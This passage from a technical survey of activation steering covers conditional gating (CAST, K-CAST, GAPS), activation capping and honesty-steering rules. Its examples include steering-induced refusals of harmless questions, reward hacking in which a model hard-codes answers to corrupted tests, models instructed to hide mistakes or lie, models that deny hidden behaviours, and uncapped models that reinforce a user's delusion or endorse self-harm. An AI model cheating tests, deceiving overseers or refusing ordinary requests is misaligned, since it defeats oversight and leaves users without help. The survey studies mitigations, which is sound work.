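Near α = 0, D is close to 1 and the log-odds follow a straight line. Further from 0, D shrinks and the curve flattens. Xu and colleagues separated the model's preference from the quality of its output by giving it pairs of opposite answers to the same prompt. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities measures preference, and their sum measures whether the model still favours sensible answers. The sum was highest near α = 0 and fell in both directions. The fitted curves explained more than 95 per cent of the variance in most cases, but the preference curve has nine adjustable parameters,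 so its close fit is weaker evidence than a close fit from the four-parameter model.

### Choosing a strength

The theory does not give the best α directly, but it narrows the search. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest two steps:

1. Raise α until the output clearly degenerates, either because a few tokens take nearly all the probability or because different prompts get the same response. The largest strength before this point is the upper limit.
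2. Between zero and that limit, choose the strength that produces the most of the behaviour while quality stays acceptable, for example while the rise in cross-entropy stays below a threshold.

A few varied prompts are usually enough for the first step. The second needs a proper measure of both behaviour and quality, and its result depends heavily on the quality limit. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) used a judge model to rate coherence out of 100 and a binary search to find strengths that scored close to 80. It then repeated the comparison at the coherence the model achieves when prompted to show the trait. The table shows trait ratings for difference-of-means vectors, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

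| Model | Steered, coherence of 80 | Steered, same coherence as prompting | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.1 | 28.9 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8 | 30.2 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.8 | 34.8 | 71.6 |

When steered text had to be as coherent as prompted text, the effect of steering fell by more than a third in the Llama models and by more than half in Qwen. Comparisons between steering methods are therefore of little use unless output quality is held equal. At the same coherence, vectors trained to imitate prompting did better, especially when the strength was chosen separately for each token.

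Steering can also increase a behaviour where it is unwanted. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering towards refusal worked best at α of about 0.3 to 0.5, where Qwen3-4B refused 90 to 95 per cent of unsafe requests. But refusals of safe requests also rose, peaking at about 52 per cent on one test set. Choosing α by testing only unsafe requests would miss this increase.

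Choosing the strength α on the test questions would make the vector look better than it is, because some strengths do well by chance. *Playing Devil's Advocate* therefore chooses α on half of its questions and tests on the other half.

Some researchers use the smallest strength that has a statistically significant effect. *Model vs. User* (2026), which steers the values a model expresses in conversation, follows this rule but describes it as a convention, not an optimum. Its results show why a higher strength may not be better. In one test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, raising the strength α from 4 to 5 changed the shift in values only from −0.33 to −0.35, while coherence fell from 28.5 to 11.6. In a test on Qwen, the shift was twice as large at α = 3 as at α = 5.

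## Using the score as an on-off switch for steering

A refusal vector strong enough to stop harmful answers usually stops harmless ones too. With such a vector added to its activations, a small Qwen model refused to name two countries that use the euro. A gate avoids this by turning steering on only for prompts that need it. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) introduced the best-known gated method, conditional activation steering (CAST). CAST uses one vector to detect a kind of prompt and another to change the answer.

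### One vector to detect, another to steer

The condition vector, c, represents a kind of prompt, such as harmful requests. The behaviour vector, v, represents what the model should do about it, such as refuse. Two vectors are needed because a model can register that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. Keeping them separate also means that any condition can trigger any behaviour. The procedure is as follows:

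1. **Build the behaviour vector.** Take 100 everyday instructions from a public dataset called Alpaca and combine each with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a helpful answer. This gives 10,000 pairs, such as "Explain dark matter" followed by "Sorry I can't" or by "Sure! Let me". Average the activations over the tokens of the opening only.
2. **Build the condition vector.** Generate 90 harmful requests for each of the 45 categories in Sorry-Bench, a test set of harmful requests, and pair each of these 4,050 requests with a random Alpaca instruction. Average the activations over the whole prompt.
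3. **Extract both directions.** For each vector, subtract the overall average from the activations and take the first principal component, separately at every layer.
4. **Set the gate.** Search for the layer, threshold and direction of comparison (above or below) that best separate harmful from harmless training prompts. Choose the steering layers and the strength α by hand.
5. **Run the model.** Compare the activation with c once, while the model reads the prompt. If the condition is met, add αv at the steering layers for every token of the answer.

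In Hermes 2 Pro, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the check happens at layer 7 and the steering at layers 15 and 17 to 24. A single check takes very little compute, but it can't react when an innocent-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer. Methods that apply a threshold at every token can, and some of them also use the threshold to set the size of the correction.

The search in step 4 covers the first half of the layers and keeps the setting with the highest F1 score:

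F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A hit is a harmful prompt that triggers steering, a miss is a harmful prompt that doesn't, and a false alarm is a harmless prompt that does.

### A score without a sign

CAST does not compare h with c directly. It projects h onto c and then takes the cosine between h and that projection. If c has length one and p = h · c, the projection is the vector pc, and

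cos(h, pc) = p(h · c) / (‖h‖ |p|) = p² / (‖h‖ |p|) = |p| / ‖h‖ = |cos(h, c)|

The result is the absolute value of the ordinary cosine score, so it doesn't show which way the activation points along c. With c = (1, 0, 0), the activations (3, 4, 0) and (−3, 4, 0) both score 0.6.

In practice, Lee and colleagues first apply tanh to each entry of the projection, which keeps it between −1 and 1. They say that this makes the method more predictable. It limits the influence of very large entries and hardly changes small ones. Reversing the activation still leaves the cosine unchanged, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), so the vector it is compared with is reversed too.

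The missing sign helps to explain why, in Hermes 2 Pro, the gate opens when the score at layer 7 is below 0.048, so that the model refuses prompts that align *less* with the "harmful" direction. Suppose that harmful prompts have an average projection of −4 onto c and harmless ones −6. The harmful prompts are further along c, but their projections have smaller absolute values. Both groups can fall on the same side of zero because CAST centres the activations when it builds c but not when it scores a new prompt, so the scored activations still contain the offset that all activations share.

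If the averages were 1 and −1 instead, c would separate the groups just as well, but the absolute values would be the same and the gate would be useless. The grid search handles the first case by trying both comparisons, and the second by moving to another layer. For the harmfulness condition, it selected "below" for three of the seven models and "above" for the other four. Centring the activation and keeping the sign would avoid both problems.

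The threshold of 0.048 is a poor guide for other models. Useful thresholds lay between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro and between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr, a model of similar size. IBM's documentation for the method lists a default of 0.5, which on Hermes would presumably turn steering on for every prompt or for none. The comparison setting in the original code is also easy to misread, because "smaller" describes the threshold. Choosing it turns steering on when the similarity is *above* the threshold.

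### Results on harmful and harmless prompts

Lee and colleagues tested the gate on 450 harmful requests from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless instructions from Alpaca, none of them used to build the vectors. The table gives the percentage that each model refused without steering, with constant steering, and with the gate.

| Model | Harmful: none | Constant | Gated | Harmless: none | Constant | Gated |
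|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Zephyr | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |

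These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are of historical interest. Still, the gate removed nearly all of the unwanted refusals and kept most of the wanted ones. For comparison, Llama 2 13B, which its developer had trained to refuse harmful requests, refused 88.4 per cent of the harmful prompts and 3.0 per cent of the harmless ones.

The refusal rates mix errors of the gate with errors of the behaviour vector, but one can roughly separate them. Suppose the gate opens on a share g of the harmful prompts, regardless of whether the model would have refused them anyway. For Hermes 2 Pro,

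83.3 = 98.0g + 19.3(1 − g), so g ≈ 0.81

The same calculation gives about 1.5 per cent for harmless prompts. By this estimate, the gate missed roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts. The behaviour vector was also at fault with Danube 3, which refused only 77 per cent of harmful prompts even under constant steering. The estimate fails for the larger Qwen model, which refused slightly more harmful prompts with the gate than under constant steering.

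The test was also fairly easy. Every harmless prompt came from Alpaca, and every harmful one came from Sorry-Bench or imitated it, so the condition vector may partly detect the style of the source. The test has no harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as "How do I kill a process on my computer?" The count of refusals is also generous, because it includes any answer containing a word such as "illegal" or "violence", which a model could easily use while complying with a harmful request.

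### Combining conditions with "or" and "not"

A second set of experiments removes much of the difference in style. Lee and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite Alpaca instructions, with similar structure and length, to involve sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health advice. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three actions for a heist". They then built a condition vector for each category by contrasting 700 of its prompts with 3,500 from the other four categories and the original instructions.

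An "or" rule turns steering on if any of its conditions is met. For example, a model can be made to refuse both hate speech and legal questions by checking for each at its own best layer, against its own threshold. The conditions need no retraining, but each one can add false positives. If five conditions each wrongly turn steering on for 2 per cent of ordinary prompts, and their errors are independent, the combined rule does so for 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 per cent.

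A "not" rule reverses the comparison, so steering turns on for exactly the prompts that previously left it off. This suits specialised assistants. For example, the developer of a health assistant can build one vector for health questions and refuse whatever fails the check, without listing everything the assistant should decline. The rule also worked on subjects that were not used to build the vectors, including gambling and malware. However, reversing the comparison swaps the two kinds of error. If the detector misses 10 per cent of health questions, the assistant will refuse 10 per cent of the questions it is meant to answer.

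How well a "not" rule worked depended on the subject. Restricting a model to hate speech, as a test, made it refuse other subjects more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions. The researchers used a separate text-embedding model to measure how far each category's prompts were from those of the other categories. Refusals of other subjects increased more when the target category was more distant. This is expected, because a single threshold has to put the target category on one side and everything else on the other. Questions about law overlap with questions about crime, so any threshold puts some prompts on the wrong side.

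Different rules can also change behaviour in different ways. For example, one can add refusal for legal questions while another subtracts it for a different subject. Such combinations often weakened the intended refusals because the rules could conflict.

### Comparing with individual examples instead of one vector

A condition vector summarises thousands of examples in one direction, which can lose the information needed to tell two kinds of activation apart. Suppose activations of one kind point at 0° and 60° and those of another kind point at 30°. Both averages point at 30°, so comparing a new activation with the averages can't show which kind it is, although comparing it with its nearest neighbours easily would.

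Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) use this idea in K-CAST, a method described in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. They study how language models, like people, sometimes accept an invalid argument because its conclusion sounds true. They generated about 16,000 short arguments in which logical validity and plausibility vary independently. For example, the argument "All apples are edible fruits. All apples are fruits. All edible fruits are fruits" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises.

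The steering vector was the average activation when the model judged arguments correctly minus the average when it judged them wrongly. Negative strengths generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and positive strengths on invalid ones. In two of the eight models, no fixed strength was better than leaving the model alone. The gate therefore chooses the sign of α and is never off. K-CAST finds the stored training activations with the highest cosine similarity to the new one and takes a majority vote on whether the argument is valid:

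h′ = h − yαv, where y = 1 if most neighbours are valid and −1 if most are invalid

They also adapted CAST to choose the sign, using one condition vector for valid arguments and one for invalid ones. In the table, the content effect measures how much accuracy varies with plausibility and validity, so lower is better.

| Model | Measure | Unsteered | CAST | K-CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Accuracy | 77.8 | 81.0 | 92.6 |
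| Llama 3.2 3B | Content effect | 17.5 | 15.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Accuracy | 85.3 | 85.9 | 85.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Content effect | 7.1 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

K-CAST did much better than CAST on Llama and slightly worse on Qwen. K-CAST's vote uses labelled examples to decide whether the argument is valid, which is the question the model is supposed to answer. Steering then pushes the model towards the vote's answer, so the gain on Llama doesn't show that Llama reasons better. K-CAST's accuracy should instead be compared with the accuracy of the vote alone. If the vote is right 93 per cent of the time, one could use its answer and ignore the model's.

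### Prompts unlike anything in the examples

A gate built from harmful and harmless requests will also receive arithmetic problems, poems and computer code. These prompts can differ from the original examples in thousands of other directions, so we can learn little about them from a low or high cosine score along one direction.

Recent tests suggest this is a serious weakness. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) compared CAST with seven other steering methods on Llama 3.1 8B. They steered the model towards traits such as power-seeking and measured the effect on unrelated abilities. The table shows part of the comparison. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, and ARC asks science questions.

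| Method | Power-seeking (1 to 4) | TruthfulQA | ARC | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.83 | 46.1 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
| Difference of means, no gate | 2.49 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| CAST | 2.04 | 58.2 | 40.5 | 41.8 |
| Their own method, SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 66.6 |

CAST had the worst average rank of the eight methods. It did less damage than steering without a gate, but a gate that worked properly would have stayed closed on arithmetic problems and left the GSM8K score at about 75. If steering does as much harm when the gate is open as it does without a gate, the gate was open on roughly half of the problems. On a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, CAST ranked second to last and the GSM8K score fell from 79.0 to 39.7.

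SKOP reduces the harm steering does on prompts that don't need it, without using a gate. It does this by removing the parts of the steering vector that draw attention away from the tokens the model most relies on.

The comparison may be unfair to CAST. Luo and colleagues applied it at all layers and used differences of means, whereas the original method checks a carefully chosen early layer and steers at selected later ones. They mention a "predefined threshold" but don't give its value. Power-seeking also lacks an obvious condition for triggering steering, such as a harmful request. Their result is best read as a warning about using CAST with generic settings.

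Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, deal with unfamiliar prompts directly. They argue that alignment with an axis doesn't show that a prompt resembles the contrasting examples, and they add a second check that measures how close the prompt is to those examples. They compute the same measure for a reference set of relevant prompts and let r be the share of that set that lies closer to the examples than the new prompt does. The steering strength is then multiplied by

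g = min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − p))

For example, with p = 0.9, a prompt closer than the farthest tenth of the reference set gets full steering, one at r = 0.95 gets half, and one farther away than the entire set gets none. This gate needs no examples of irrelevant prompts, such as poems or computer code, because its reference set contains only relevant ones.

They also tried a simpler version of the gate, based on the distance to the nearest undesired examples, with four steering methods fitted to TruthfulQA on Llama 3.1 8B. With the gate, scores on GSM8K and MMLU stayed close to those of the unsteered model. The gate lowered TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 percentage points, presumably because it also weakened steering on some questions that needed it.

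### Gating each entry of the activation

CAST adds the whole steering vector when its gate opens. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds two more gates that select which of the activation's entries to change.

The first gate is fixed in advance and keeps only entries that carry information about the behaviour. For each entry, it estimates the probability that a random undesired example has a higher value than a random desired one. An uninformative entry would give 0.5. With n₁ undesired and n₂ desired examples, chance alone would scatter the estimate around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

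σ₀ = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12n₁n₂))

GAPS keeps an entry if its estimate is more than 7σ₀ from 0.5. With 700 examples of each kind, σ₀ is 0.015, so the estimate must be below 0.39 or above 0.61. With 5,000 of each, the cutoffs are 0.46 and 0.54.

The other gate works while the model is generating text. For each entry, it fits one normal distribution to the values in the undesired examples and another to the values in the desired ones. It changes the entry only if the entry's current value is more likely under the undesired distribution. For example, if the undesired mean is 2, the desired mean is 0 and the standard deviations are equal, the gate changes an entry at 1.6 but not one at 0.4.

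Fereidouni and colleagues tested this on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. They added GAPS to CAST and to DSAS, a method that scales steering by a probe's output instead of switching it on or off. For each combination, they report the lowest percentage of toxic continuations at any steering strength that kept perplexity (a measure of prediction error) within 5 per cent of normal and an MMLU measure within 3 per cent.

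| Method | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52 | 6.42 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14 | 2.12 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48 | 2.32 |

Most of the improvement came from the gate that checks current values. The best result was 24 toxic continuations out of 5,000 (0.48 per cent), against 176 for DSAS alone. That figure is slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the 7σ₀ cut-off on the same model and task. But the other cut-offs they tried gave between 0.40 and 0.70 per cent, so the choice made little difference.

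Gating single entries helps, which is a little surprising because in principle they have no special status. Real models may use some entries in a consistent way, or the gates may help mainly by making a smaller change once the activation already looks acceptable.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

Any threshold trades misses against false alarms, and the right balance depends on how common the condition is and how much each error costs. If a share π of prompts meets the condition, the expected cost per prompt is

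π × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Here is an invented example with 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful. Each false alarm adds 1 to the total penalty, and the last three columns show that total for different penalties per miss.

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Miss costs 5 | Miss costs 20 | Miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 5 | 990 | 1,015 | 1,090 | **1,490** |
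| Medium | 18 | 198 | 288 | **558** | 1,998 |
| Strict | 40 | 30 | **230** | 830 | 4,030 |

Each threshold gives the lowest total penalty for one of the three miss penalties. CAST's grid search can't take the miss penalty into account, because F1 counts a miss and a false alarm equally and half of the training set is harmful. On a balanced set, the loose threshold in this example has an F1 of 0.93, the medium one 0.89 and the strict one 0.75. The search would therefore choose the loose threshold, which gives the highest total penalty of the three when the penalty for a miss is 5 or 20.

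The gate's trade-off depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. In Hermes 2 Pro, the gate raised refusals by 64 percentage points on harmful prompts and by 1.4 points on harmless ones. At those rates, it would add about two refusals of harmless prompts for every added refusal of a harmful one if one prompt in 100 were harmful, and about 22 if one in 1,000 were.

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single prompt. Let P be the probability that the prompt is harmful, given its score. Opening the gate is worthwhile if P × cost of a miss exceeds (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm, or

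P > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the gate should open at any probability above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. The GAPS gate that checks current values applies this rule to each entry, with a cut-off of one half, and assumes that desired and undesired text are equally common. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest lowering the assumed share of undesired text where most text is harmless, but they have not tested this.

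The harm from a false alarm or a miss also depends on the steering. A false alarm with a strong refusal vector leaves the user without an answer, while one with a mild change of tone may do no harm. A miss only matters if steering would have worked. It therefore makes sense to choose the threshold and the strength α together, and to evaluate the final answers as well as the gate's accuracy.

When the condition is rare, the false-alarm rate needs the most careful measurement. A test on 500 harmless prompts can't reliably distinguish a rate of 0.1 per cent from a rate of 0.5 per cent, because the expected numbers of false alarms are only 0.5 and 2.5. A service that handles a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly steer about 1,000 answers a day at the lower rate and 5,000 at the higher.

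## Correcting activations whose score leaves a set range

A gate that adds a fixed vector whenever an activation crosses a threshold makes the same correction whether the activation is just past the threshold or well beyond it. Three newer rules check the projection at every token and use it to decide both whether to correct the activation and by how much. They leave an activation unchanged if its projection is already high enough, so in principle a model could run with such a rule always on.

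### Three rules for a low projection

Let v point towards the wanted behaviour, so that a low projection is the sign of trouble. Activation capping, which *The Assistant Axis* introduced, raises any projection below a limit τ to exactly τ:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

With τ = 10, a projection of 4 makes the min term −6, so the rule adds 6v and the projection becomes 10. A projection of 12 makes the min term 0, so nothing changes. Despite its name, this version of capping sets a lower limit. Replacing min with max sets an upper limit, which suits a direction that represents something unwanted.

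Herbster and colleagues propose two alternatives. Both act only when the projection is below a boundary m, the point at which a logistic-regression probe gives a probability of one half. Steer-to-target-projection moves every such token to one value t:

h′ = h + (t − h · v)v

Steer-to-mirror-projection reflects the token across the boundary, so that it ends up as far above m as it started below:

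h′ = h + 2(m − h · v)v

Here is what the three rules do to a few projections when the limit and the boundary are both 0 and the target is 2.5:

| Projection before | Capping | Steer to target | Steer to mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Capping makes the smallest change that brings the activation back into range. Steering to a target creates a jump at the boundary. Tokens scoring −0.1 and 0.1 start out almost identical, but the lower one ends up far above the other. Mirroring has no such jump, because a token near the boundary hardly moves. But it reverses the order of the tokens it corrects, so the one with the lowest honesty score ends up with the highest. The only obvious benefit is that the tokens that seem to need the most correction get the largest push.

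Herbster and colleagues used much stronger corrections than a simple target or mirror image. They multiply the mirror correction by a strength α, which puts a token 2α − 1 times as far above the boundary as it was below. For honesty they chose α = 4, so −0.1 becomes 0.7 and −3 becomes 21. When they correct to a target instead, that target is the average projection of the desired examples plus α standard deviations, with α = 36 for honesty.

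Thirty-six standard deviations is a smaller shift than it sounds, because the standard deviation is that of response averages, which vary much less than single tokens. If a response had 100 tokens that varied independently, 36 standard deviations of the average would equal 3.6 of a single token. Even so, the rule moves activations past the typical honest response instead of just returning them to it. Both honesty settings were the largest values tried, so the best strength may lie outside the range searched.

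### Capping along the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* applies capping to the direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from the other characters it can play. The researchers tested it on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, setting the limit at the 1st, 25th, 50th or 75th percentile of the 912,000 projections they had recorded. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and capability.

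Capping had to cover several neighbouring layers to have a useful effect, presumably because later layers can lower the projection again. The best setting covered 8 of 64 layers in Qwen (46 to 53) and 16 of 80 in Llama (56 to 71). Both ranges lie well past the middle of each model.

The 25th percentile is also close to the average score for default answers, so if their scores are spread evenly around that average, about half of them fall below the limit. Capping changes these too, though mostly by small amounts, which makes it less selective than you would expect from the formula.

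The main test used 1,100 prompts, each pairing a harmful request with an instruction to play a character likely to go along with it. Without steering, such prompts produced harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time across the study's three models, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the harmful questions alone. Capping cut the number of harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent. A cut of that size from the unsteered rates would leave 26 to 35 per cent of answers harmful, still well above the rates for the questions alone.

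The researchers measured capabilities on four benchmarks: IFEval for following precise instructions, MMLU Pro for general knowledge, GSM8K for mathematics and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. The chosen settings barely changed the scores, and some raised them slightly. That is a good result for an intervention on up to a fifth of the layers at every token. However, the researchers chose the limit and the layers using the same prompts and benchmarks on which they reported results, so the results would probably be a little worse on new ones.

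None of the four benchmarks includes fiction or role-play, where capping would probably do the most damage. To write a convincing villain, for example, the model needs to leave the assistant persona.

The study also replays four long conversations with capping switched on. In one, a user becomes convinced that Qwen is conscious and mentions that relatives are worried. The uncapped model replies, "You're not losing touch with reality", while the capped model answers cautiously and doesn't reinforce the belief. In two others, a distressed user withdraws from other people. The uncapped models encourage this, and Llama eventually endorses what looks like a wish to die. With capping, both models suggest contact with other people, and Llama's replies identify the signs of a crisis. In the fourth, Qwen still plays a dealer in inside information but refuses the harmful requests or suggests ethical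 alternatives.

These replays show what the percentages can mean for a user, but they are weak tests. The user's messages were written in reply to the uncapped model, so they don't show how a person would have responded to the capped one. The researchers also used these conversations to check their choice of settings.

The effect of capping depends on the exact direction used. The first principal component of the character averages resembles the Assistant Axis, and adding it to activations has similar effects, but capping along it reduced harmful answers less than capping along the Assistant Axis in both models.

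### Capping compared with adding a fixed vector

The argument for capping is that it makes smaller changes to fewer tokens, so it should do less damage than adding the same vector to every token. Meek, Cox and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026). They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with corrupted tests, so that it could pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. They also gave it the original problems to check that it could still program.

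Their direction represents cheating, so capping here sets an upper limit on the projection. The direction is the difference between the mean activations on segments where the model commits to a hack and on segments where it declines one, all taken from 24 earlier transcripts. The table gives percentages of 60 runs, two for each of 30 problems.

| Intervention | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved the original |
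|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 60 | 75 |
| Upper limit of 0 | 10 | 67 | 75 |
| Upper limit of −8 | 3 | 72 | 77 |
| Upper limit of −16 | 0 | 85 | 73 |
| Adding −2v | 3 | 80 | 72 |
| Adding −4v | 2 | 88 | 70 |
| Adding −6v | 0 | 78 | 77 |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2 | 78 | 77 |

Both methods nearly eliminated cheating, and neither clearly reduced the model's ability to solve the original problems. With 60 runs, a solution rate of 75 per cent has a 90 per cent confidence interval from 65 to 83, so the test can't rule out a moderate loss. It also doesn't support the idea that capping is safer in practice. Lowering the limit applies the cap to more tokens, so the settings that prevent the most cheating are also the least selective.

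Lower limits did worse when Meek and colleagues tried them on another direction, built from reasoning that cites written rules against cheating. Raising low projections along this direction left cheating at 10 to 22 per cent, while adding the direction to the activations at every token reduced it to 3 per cent. A lower limit along v is the same operation as an upper limit along −v, so the use of a lower limit can't in itself explain the worse result. The limits they tried may have moved the activations too little, or it may help to strengthen the direction even where it is already present.

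The thresholds set for programming did not carry over to ordinary written requests, where the projections were distributed differently, so the researchers had to set them again using 91 examples. On the remaining 309, the model cheated 42 per cent of the time without steering. The best setting with a limit reduced this to 18 per cent, with 8 per cent of answers degenerate. Adding a vector trained for the same purpose reduced it to 12 per cent, with 6 per cent degenerate.

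### Steering a dishonest model towards honesty

Herbster and colleagues compared uniform steering, which adds the same vector to every token, with their target and mirror rules. They used system prompts to instruct Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B to hide their mistakes or to be dismissive towards people in distress, then steered against the instruction. They applied each method at the layer and strength they had picked in their search.

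They also tested honesty on MASK, which separates lying from being wrong (*The MASK Benchmark*, 2025). Neutral questions establish what the model treats as true, then a second prompt gives it a reason to say otherwise, such as a role in which the truth is inconvenient. An answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's earlier answers.

The table shows the results of honesty steering on Llama. The first column is a judge model's rating out of 100 under the dishonest system prompt. The other two are percentages on MASK and on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

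| Method | Honesty rating | MASK | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24 | 53.6 | 82.2 |
| Uniform | 75 | 77.1 | about 69 |
| Steer to target | 77 | 81.2 | 65.8 |
| Steer to mirror | 62 | 75.5 | 78.9 |

All three methods made the model much more honest, and the gains on MASK are impressive because the direction came from unrelated scenarios. But the methods that increased honesty more also made the model lose more knowledge. The mirror rule may balance honesty and knowledge better than uniform steering, or it may simply be a weaker intervention. Finding out which requires comparing the methods at the same MMLU score.

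On Qwen, uniform steering raised the MASK score from 63.2 per cent without steering to 78.8 per cent, the target rule raised it to 78.4 and the mirror rule to 76.0. Under the dishonest system prompt, uniform steering was clearly the best, with an honesty rating of 80, compared with 66 for the target rule and 54 for the mirror rule. The selective rules did not give stronger control, so the argument for using them depends on their side effects.

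The target and mirror rules had smaller side effects than uniform steering in long conversations. The researchers had a second copy of the model play the user, over 5 turns for honesty and 10 for compassion. They counted repeated four-word sequences and reused sentences, defined as those whose text embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any sentence from an earlier turn. Uniform steering added the most repetition beyond what is normal as a conversation grows, followed by the target rule and then the mirror rule. In the compassion conversations, coherence also declined from turn to turn under uniform steering but held steady under the other two.

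The target and mirror rules showed their clearest advantage over uniform steering on a behaviour that the researchers had not used while developing them. A system prompt told Llama to insult people, which lowered its non-toxicity rating from 89 to 20. All three methods brought the rating back up to between 79 and 85. The researchers then had a judge compare steered and unsteered answers to ordinary requests, where a win rate of 50 per cent means no loss of quality. The target rule's win rate stayed between 44 and 51 per cent at every strength, and the mirror rule's between 49 and 53. Uniform steering's win rate fell to 6 per cent at the strength that had brought the non-toxicity rating back up. The comparison is slightly uneven because the toxicity ratings come from steering at layer 26 and the win rates from layer 29, but the gap is very large.

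Much of the effect came from steering the prompt's tokens. When the researchers steered only the tokens that Llama generated, honesty reached 38 to 42 instead of 62 to 77. Qwen showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model begins to answer. If so, these results provide less evidence about whether the rules can correct a model that becomes dishonest halfway through an answer.

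### Dishonesty that doesn't come from an instruction

Herbster and colleagues then applied the same honesty direction to Llama in three settings where no system prompt told the model to hide its mistakes.

In a version of the party game Among Us, two impostors try to avoid detection by lying to the other players. Steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49 per cent to 95 per cent with the target rule and to 80 per cent with the mirror rule. The researchers argue that the increase must come from the impostors' honesty and not from worse play, because neither rule measurably reduces capability. Their MMLU results do show a loss for the target rule on Llama, so the mirror rule's result is better evidence that honesty caused the increase.

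AuditBench contains models that have learned a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. An AI agent tries to identify the behaviour. It succeeded about 43 per cent of the time without steering, 35 to 39 per cent with the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool, and 83 to 91 per cent with the new direction and rules. The researchers credit both the rules and the new examples, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

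Fine-tuning Llama on risky financial advice made it misbehave on unrelated questions too. Its honesty score on MASK fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent, and steering raised it to 79.4 with the target rule and 74.6 with the mirror rule. The direction came from the model before fine-tuning, so a developer could in principle build it once and keep using it. Fine-tuning also raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent, and steering lowered it only to 24.2 with the target rule and 20.8 with the mirror rule.

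### When neutral text falls below the boundary

The target rule lowered the MMLU score by 16 points, more than the 13 points lost with uniform steering. The probe was trained to separate honest answers from dishonest ones, but most text is neither. On Llama, tokens from ordinary questions had projections near or below the honesty boundary, so the rule moved them all the way to the target as if they were dishonest.

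The mirror rule used the same boundary but lost only about 3 points. This is expected from the formulas, because a neutral token slightly below the boundary gets a small correction under the mirror rule and a full-sized one under the target rule. The target rule's loss also depends on the model and the behaviour. It lost at most 0.6 points on Qwen for honesty, and only 4 points on Llama when steering towards compassion.

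This failure could also inflate the honesty results. In the original scoring of MASK, a model that answers the neutral questions inconsistently doesn't count as lying. If steering is also on during those questions, a method that damages knowledge could therefore raise the score by making those answers less consistent. This can't explain all the gains, since Qwen's MASK score rose by 15 points with hardly any loss on MMLU. But it is a reason to trust the mirror rule's 75.5 per cent on Llama more than the target rule's 81.2 per cent.

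A simple precaution is to compute projections on ordinary text before choosing the boundary. If a large share would fall below it, one can lower the boundary or use a rule that makes only small corrections to activations just below it. Capping is one such rule, because it raises a projection only as far as the boundary.

### Is steering better than prompting?

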